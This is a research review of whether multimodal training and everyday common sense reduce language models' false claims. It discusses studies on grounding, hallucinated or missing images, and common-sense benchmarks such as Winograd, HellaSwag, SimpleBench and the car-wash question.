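Others defend a narrower version of the claim. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected the scores for similarity that arises by chance. They then found little evidence of overall convergence, but the models still matched on which items were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that neighbours in such small collections are only a coarse measure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports that the link between model size and convergence weakens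 when the test requires distances to match more closely.

Coarse agreement would do little to prevent most false claims. A model can correctly place unemployment rates near other economic statistics and still give Alder County's rate as 4.7% instead of 5.2%.

### Drawing out what a text-only model knows

A text-only model may contain more information about appearances than its first response suggests. Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3 models captions and prompted them to imagine seeing or hearing what the captions described. As the largest model wrote its continuation, its internal vectors became more like an image model's after the "see" prompt and more like an audio model's after the "hear" prompt.

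When the caption was just the name of a dish, nasi goreng Pattaya, the model normally wrote about Thailand and neighbouring countries. With the "see" prompt, it described fried rice, an omelette and sauce, and the captions it then treated as most similar were about other food. Adding random visual words to the captions made the match worse, so the effect depends on details that suit the scene.

Wang and colleagues had a text-only model answer 2,334 yes-or-no questions about images using only captions. Asking it to imagine the scene raised its score slightly, from 64.8% to 67.1%, or about 55 more correct answers. Its score did not improve on questions involving calculation or translation.

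Smell, touch and movement are harder to learn from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini. Each comparison in the table covers one model and one feature. A model counts as matching people unless there was good evidence that it agreed with individual raters less than they agreed with one another.

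| Kind of feature | Example for "flower" | Comparisons in which the model matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or movement | How exciting or calming it is | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much people experience it by smelling | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much people experience it through actions of the torso | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounts for all six matches in the last two rows. It learned from images as well as text, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 was greatest on features related to sight, such as how easy a word is to picture. This fits the idea that images helped, but GPT-4 is also thought to be far larger than GPT-3.5.

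Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, tried to reduce that problem by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which they believe is similar in size but also handles audio and video. GPT-4o was no better at rating how strongly words evoke the senses. Both models accept images, so the comparison does not settle whether images help.

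A model that gives poor ratings may still have much of the relevant information but use it badly when asked for a number. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which training models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their other ratings.

### The same model with and without images

A cleaner test compares a language model with a version that developers then trained on images. In an early comparison of this kind in 2021, Tian Yun, Chen Sun and Ellie Pavlick found that two models trained on images or video did not significantly outperform text-only versions on language tasks.

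Mickus and colleagues compared equally accurate models by checking how often pairs of them made the same prediction from English text, and found a very small difference. About 52% of the time, a pair trained on the same kinds of input agreed more than a pair trained on different kinds, where 50% would mean no difference.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned annotated pictures into written descriptions and asked models yes-or-no questions about them. If the description mentioned a dog, a question might ask about an animal instead, so the model had to know that dogs are animals. A model earned credit for a question only if it also correctly answered four variants in which the researchers had replaced the dog with something unrelated.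 In six of the seven pairs of models, the version trained on images did better.

But when Qin and colleagues asked the models direct questions, such as whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The models also arranged such categories internally in nearly identical ways, with correlations of at least 0.95. Image training therefore seems to have helped the models apply what they already knew.

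The models may have improved because of extra practice with text about scenes, rather than because of the images themselves. Developers train them on captions and on questions about pictures, which provide that practice. The researchers did rule out the simplest shortcut, answering from the question alone, by showing that most of the models did little better than chance without the descriptions.

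Results on general language tests are mixed. Qin and colleagues cite a gain of about 8 points for one model, FLAVA, but see more evidence of harm than of benefit. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, did worse on the same text questions than Vicuna, the language model it was built on, and was overconfident.

*A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026), the newest comparison, used a task on which mental pictures should help. Models were given short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, and were asked how many of each there would be. Each line of code gives the coordinates of one edge, and the edges are in random order. The model has to work out which edges belong together and then, because both shapes have four sides, estimate the angles to tell them apart.

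Qwen 2.5 and Pixtral, two vision-language models, did far better when they received the finished drawing than when they received only the code. With only the code, they did about as well as the matching text-only models, with or without examples and written reasoning. Their internal vectors also contained no more information about the shapes than those of the text-only models.

Singh and colleagues then trained a copy of the Qwen model to produce, from the code, the internal vectors it would have had if it had received the picture. They gave it no shape counts during this training, but its counting improved, even on drawings more complex than those it had trained on. This suggests that images could improve answers to text questions if developers trained for that directly, but so far the result covers only one artificial task.

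### Learning on the scale of a child

Images might matter more to a model trained on very little text. A child learns to talk from far less language than a chatbot is trained on, and can see what people are talking about. In 2024, Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas trained small models with and without pictures and found that pictures helped the models learn word meanings when there was little text, but hardly at all otherwise.

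Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a small model learns such links. They trained models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes such as "takes book from mother". They gave "book" in a note and "book" in speech unrelated code numbers, so the model had to learn the connection.

They measured the connection by how much a matching note raised the probability of the spoken word:

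gain = ln [ P(word | matching note) ÷ P(word | other note) ]

If a note about a book raised the probability of the spoken word from 2% to 8%, the gain would be ln 4, or 1.39. The models learned the connection, and the result was similar when photographs replaced the notes. Wu and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism, in which the model copies information from the scene to the point where it predicts the word. The experiment shows how a model learns to use a scene, but it does not show whether this makes the model's claims about the world more accurate.

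### Has anyone counted false claims?

The closest evidence comes from tests designed for other purposes. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as law and medicine, tests factual knowledge among other things. Qin and colleagues cite a report that Molmo, a vision-language model, scored lower on MMLU than its text-only base model. Some of LLaVA's poor results were also on MMLU.

*TruthfulQA*, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, is an even closer test. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) reports scores for two vision-language models before and after extra training that focused on the parts of the data where the image mattered most. One model's score rose from 45.86 to 46.01 and the other's fell from 46.53 to 46.42, both negligible changes. Both models had already learned from images, so the result shows only that using images better did not make them more truthful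 in text.

A proper experiment would train two models on the same text, train one of them on images as well, and count the false claims each makes when given only text. None of the comparisons above does this.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Once a model accepts images, it can also make mistakes about them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) names two standard tests for invented objects, CHAIR and POPE. CHAIR compares a model's caption with a list of what is in the image. Its main score is

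objects mentioned but absent ÷ all objects mentioned.

If a photo shows a plate and a fork, and the caption mentions a plate, a fork, a knife and a glass, the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. A model can improve its score by mentioning fewer things, much as it can avoid errors by declining to answer.

POPE instead uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a knife in the image. In its hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear with something in the photo. If the photo shows a dining table without a knife, a model that relies on what is usually on dining tables will wrongly answer yes.

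FACTS Multimodal, part of Google's set of factuality tests, asks for longer answers and also requires knowledge of the world. It has about 1,500 questions about photographs, charts and other images. For each question, people wrote a list of relevant facts and marked the essential ones. A language model then judges whether an answer covers the essential facts, and whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. An answer must pass both checks to count as accurate. These are some of the scores from December 2025:

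| Model | Covers the essential facts | Free of contradictions | Accurate (passes both checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4% | 57.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 64.7% | 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 51.1% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4 | 57.8% | 32.0% | 25.7% |

The best model failed on more than half the questions, but not always because it misread the image. In one example, a model correctly identified a Mexican locomotive but gave the wrong date for its introduction, which is an error of memory. In another, a model described a mural's letters and colours correctly, and its answer was inaccurate only because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when it was in black below.

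The judge is also stricter than human reviewers. When Cheng and colleagues compared the two, the reviewers had marked only 63% of the contradictions the judge reported, and the judge found 78% of those the reviewers had marked. It therefore reported about a quarter more contradictions than they did (0.783 ÷ 0.634 = 1.23), so the models may be somewhat more accurate than the table suggests.

### Describing pictures nobody supplied

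Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions about images that were not attached, such as what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, when they should have pointed out that there was no image. With the extra instructions that testers often add to such questions, most models described missing images 90% to 100% of the time.

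The invented details included car number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images. Many answers were "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but answers that named a disease, such as a heart attack or melanoma, were more common overall. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore get an alarming diagnosis.

The same habit can inflate test scores. On six widely used benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy when the researchers removed the images. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that normally scores 70% would still score about 50% by guessing at random, which is 71% of its usual accuracy.

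Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Luck cannot explain this result, so the model must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A high score on that benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

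Models can still use images. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested them on questions that are hard to answer from the wording alone. Open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image, but only 5% to 9% without it. Questions written directly from the image were harder. In the published comparison, open models answered 10% to 16% of these correctly, and proprietary models 27% to 38%.

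### Why habits from text can win

Asadi and colleagues suspect the problem starts in training. A vision-language model is usually built on a language model that is already very good at predicting text. If the words of a question are enough to predict the answer, using the picture does little to improve the model's predictions.

The usual training penalty, −ln *p*, shows how little. Suppose 99% of the dogs in the training pictures have four legs. A model that ignores the picture and gives "four" a probability of 0.99 has an average penalty of

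−(0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01) = 0.056.

Looking at the picture could reduce the model's loss by at most 0.056 per question. If the question is about the colour of the dog's collar, and five colours are equally common, looking at the picture could reduce the loss by ln 5, or 1.61. Training therefore pushes the model almost 30 times harder to look at collars than to count legs. When a user uploads a photo of a three-legged dog, the model may well answer "four". This may also help explain why, in Xie and Alanwar's tests, many answers copied the text when it disagreed with the picture.

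The explanation is plausible, but Asadi and colleagues have not confirmed it by examining the models' internal workings. They did find that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. They take this as a sign that a model behaves differently when the prompt implies there is an image.

Developers can check for the problem by asking each question with and without its image and comparing the answers. If the answers are much the same, the model may not be using the image. Asadi and colleagues report that a system for interpreting heart scans, which made such comparisons before answering, completely stopped describing images it had not been given and kept its diagnostic accuracy. The extra runs take time and computing power, and a matching answer is not always wrong. For example, a model that says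 a dog has four legs will usually be right even if it ignores the image.

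## Whether current models still lack common sense

The best models now do about as well as people on a well-known test of everyday trick questions, but models released as recently as spring 2026 still overlooked obvious requirements that a question didn't state. Better common sense would probably improve their practical advice more than their factual accuracy, because most fabricated dates, names and citations are plausible.

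### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with pairs of sentences that differ by only a word or two. In one sentence of the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large, meaning the trophy. In the other, "it" is too small, meaning the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so always picking the nearest noun, for example, would be right only half the time.

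*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs entered the only contest, in 2016, and that the best got 58% of a set of similar pronoun questions right. Most of the other programs relied on explicit knowledge, but their developers had supplied only what the published examples required, and they did no better than chance on new examples. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences by training a language model called BERT further on pronoun questions. By November, another group had reached 90.1% with a similar model and more practice questions. People had scored about 92% on a sample of the same sentences.

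Ernest Davis wrote most of the sentences, and he and Gary Marcus are among those who did not take this as proof of common sense. They had assumed that a program would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people seem to use it. But 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association. For example, when a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, a program can choose "roof" because "repaired" appears with that word far more often than with "tree". Kocijan and colleagues also cite experiments in which scores dropped significantly after researchers tightened the scoring and corrected for such clues. Even when models chose the right noun, they often could not pick the right explanation for it.

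### WinoGrande and HellaSwag

WinoGrande was meant to be a larger and harder version of the test. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and software removed those that a model could solve from statistical patterns. Many of the remaining sentences were still faulty. In one, the reader must decide whether the tables or the tablecloths "were square", but the sentence has already described the tables as round and the tablecloths as square. The software had also removed one sentence from many pairs, which weakened the protection that pairing gives against shortcuts. A model soon scored 91%, compared with 94% for people.

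*HellaSwag* (2019) tests whether a model can choose the most sensible of four endings to a short text. It replaced a similar test on which BERT had nearly matched human scores soon after that test was released. An early GPT model wrote the wrong endings, one of which advises stopping at a red light for no more than two seconds.

Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public test set. It found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them, including a recommendation to choose "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. In 8.0% of the questions, more than one ending was correct. The researchers then removed the opening text, so that models saw only the endings. Qwen 2.5, with 32 billion parameters, still got 70% right, compared with 92% with the text and 25% by chance. Much of a high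 score on HellaSwag therefore reflects an ability to spot badly written endings.

### SimpleBench and the human baseline

SimpleBench is a newer set of trick questions about space, time and social situations. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, it has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five attempts. The human baseline is 83.7%. The early scores come from SimpleBench itself, and the September scores come from a page by the browser company Tabbit, *SimpleBench* (2026).

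| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (November 2025) | 76.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (September 2026) | 86.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 86.6% |

The human baseline comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, chance alone could move it by about five points either way, so the best models roughly match people, but it is unclear whether they surpass them. Human baselines can also mislead for other reasons. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines an earlier comparison on simple statements and argues that it overestimated people and underestimated the models.

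*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested whether models get easy questions right every time, using 544 prompts in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on that measure, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Most of the drop would occur even if errors were independent, since a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam. The exam is therefore stronger evidence that models misread pictures than that they lack everyday knowledge.

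### Walk or drive to the car wash?

In February 2026 a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but some chatbots recommended walking. According to IBM, sceptics took this answer as proof that AI isn't intelligent, while others blamed the question for being unclear.

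In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times for Opper, an AI company. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok 4. Another 15 were right sometimes, and 33 never were, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, about the same rate as among 10,000 people, 71.5% of whom correctly chose "drive". The human result gives some support to those who blame the question for the models' errors, although the people had no particular reason to think carefully. In a later Opper poll, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 of 35 models still chose walking.

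More reasoning does not reliably help. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, and the non-reasoning version was never right. But Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro was always wrong, while Sonar Pro correctly recommended driving four times. The reason given was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

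Sonar Pro's argument shows why one question is a poor test. A model may also have learned that "drive" is the safe answer. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked for this by changing each question so that the hidden requirement no longer applied. For instance, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.

They wrote 100 such pairs, with human raters confirming the answers. In one pair the only change is from a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. The score is

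selectivity = P(cautious choice | requirement applies) − P(cautious choice | it does not).

A model that always makes the cautious choice, such as driving, scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. These are some of the results:

| | Right when the requirement applies | Right when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 0.82 |
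| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 0.87 |

All ten models tested were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a real requirement. The human figures slightly overstate human performance, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the raters mostly agreed.

Models also still make the original mistake. On questions where an object has to be at the destination, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time on these questions. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

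Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven open models. Six preferred walking over short distances and switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The purpose of the trip made them somewhat more likely to choose driving at every distance, but it did not determine their choice, whereas it would for a person who had noticed the problem.

Telling four models to think step by step changed their selectivity by no more than about 0.01 in either direction. The models were already using their default reasoning settings, so this is evidence that adding the instruction has little effect, not that reasoning in general is unhelpful.

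### Knowing a fact and using it

A model that recommends walking to a car wash almost certainly has the information that the car must be there to be cleaned. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, argue that such failures come from not applying knowledge rather than lacking it. They wrote 1,145 requests that are impossible to carry out, such as a plan to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and padded them with numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best but avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept questions that had made a model fail.

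They then took cases in which a model had mentioned the problem but gone along with the request anyway. When asked about the underlying fact on its own, four models corrected themselves more than 90% of the time. The models had already noticed the problem in those cases, so this is weaker support than it sounds and doesn't show what they know about the traps they missed completely.

Telling two models to check whether the task was feasible also raised their scores substantially. But every task in the set is impossible, so a model that rejected every request would score 100%. The lack of feasible tasks matters in practice, because Li and colleagues found that asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions hardly changed its accuracy when a requirement applied, but made it invent requirements more often when none did.

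### Adding everyday facts

If models mostly fail to use the facts they already encode, giving them more may not help much. Early experiments with knowledge bases were discouraging. In 2019, a BERT system that used ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday facts, scored 75.5% on the Winograd sentences, only one sentence better than the 75.1% scored by a similar system without ConceptNet.

Later systems used more elaborate methods to reason over such facts. *QA-GNN* (2021) describes a system based on a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between entries. Its developers argued that the graph gives a model a structure for reasoning about the things in a question. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GNN is a Counter?*, found that a very simple counting module beat all existing networks of this kind on two popular tests. One of the tests, CommonsenseQA, includes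 a question about where one would not want a fox, and the answer is a hen house. Counting may work because right answers tend to have more links to the words in the question.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, swapped the relevant entries in five systems for random ones. In one test of labelling medical terms, the score was 92.5 without entries, 94.0 with relevant ones and 93.9 with random ones. Replacing the entries with random numbers worked about as well. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the entries as noise, and that a little noise during training can itself be useful.

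This result is often a poor guide to common sense today, because the entries were mostly encyclopedic, medical or financial, and the models were mostly small ones from around 2019 that needed extra training to use the entries. On one test, a smaller, cleaner set of general concepts, such as that Grumpy Cat was a cat and therefore an animal, did clearly better than random entries, scoring 87.3 against 83.4.

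For current models, the closest comparison comes from Li and colleagues. They added either a relevant fact, such as the couch being far too heavy to carry, or an irrelevant one, such as its cover being light grey. The relevant fact raised accuracy by 16 points more than the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, but by at most 7 for the other models, which had less room to improve. The irrelevant fact had almost no effect. So these models use a relevant fact when given one.

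Finding that fact is harder without knowing in advance, as Li and colleagues did, what each model is likely to miss. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) added less carefully chosen facts to the car-wash question, including the car's model and where it was parked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 0% to 30%. Instructing the model to describe the situation and the task before answering raised accuracy to 85% without any added facts. The follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports that the same instructions worked 100 times out of 100 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but at most 30% of the time inside a long prompt like those in commercial products.

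### Which false claims common sense could catch

Recommending a walk to the car wash is bad advice, but the answer may contain no false statements. Fifty metres is a short distance, and walking does save fuel. Fabrication is nearly the opposite problem, because a fabricated claim is false but sounds reasonable.

| | Everyday knowledge can rule it out | Everyday knowledge cannot rule it out |
|---|---|---|
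| Date | Adam Kalai's birthday is 31 June | Adam Kalai's birthday is 3 July |
| Name | Aristotle won the Turing Award | Silvio Micali, who won it, was born in Latin America |
| Citation | A 1987 court ruling quotes a 2015 article | An invented ruling has an ordinary title and a likely date |

Common sense can rule out 31 June as a date, but not DeepSeek-V3's guess of 3 July or any other date in the calendar. Models produce text that resembles their training text, so most of their inventions will be plausible enough that common sense cannot rule them out. It also cannot rule out claims that cite a real paper for something the paper does not contain, which were the most common remaining error when models could search for research papers.

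Common sense is more useful when a system also has reliable facts. *CommonWhy* (Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner, 2026) contains 15,000 questions that require both, using facts from Wikidata. One question is why An Chang-ok could not have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979, and people can't vote before they are born. Recent models, including o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, often made up facts and reasoned badly when answering such questions, although similar models do well on older tests of common sense.

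With the right dates, the rule about voting would show that the claim that An had voted for Choi was false. If the model made up a birth year of 1950, applying the same rule would not reveal the error.
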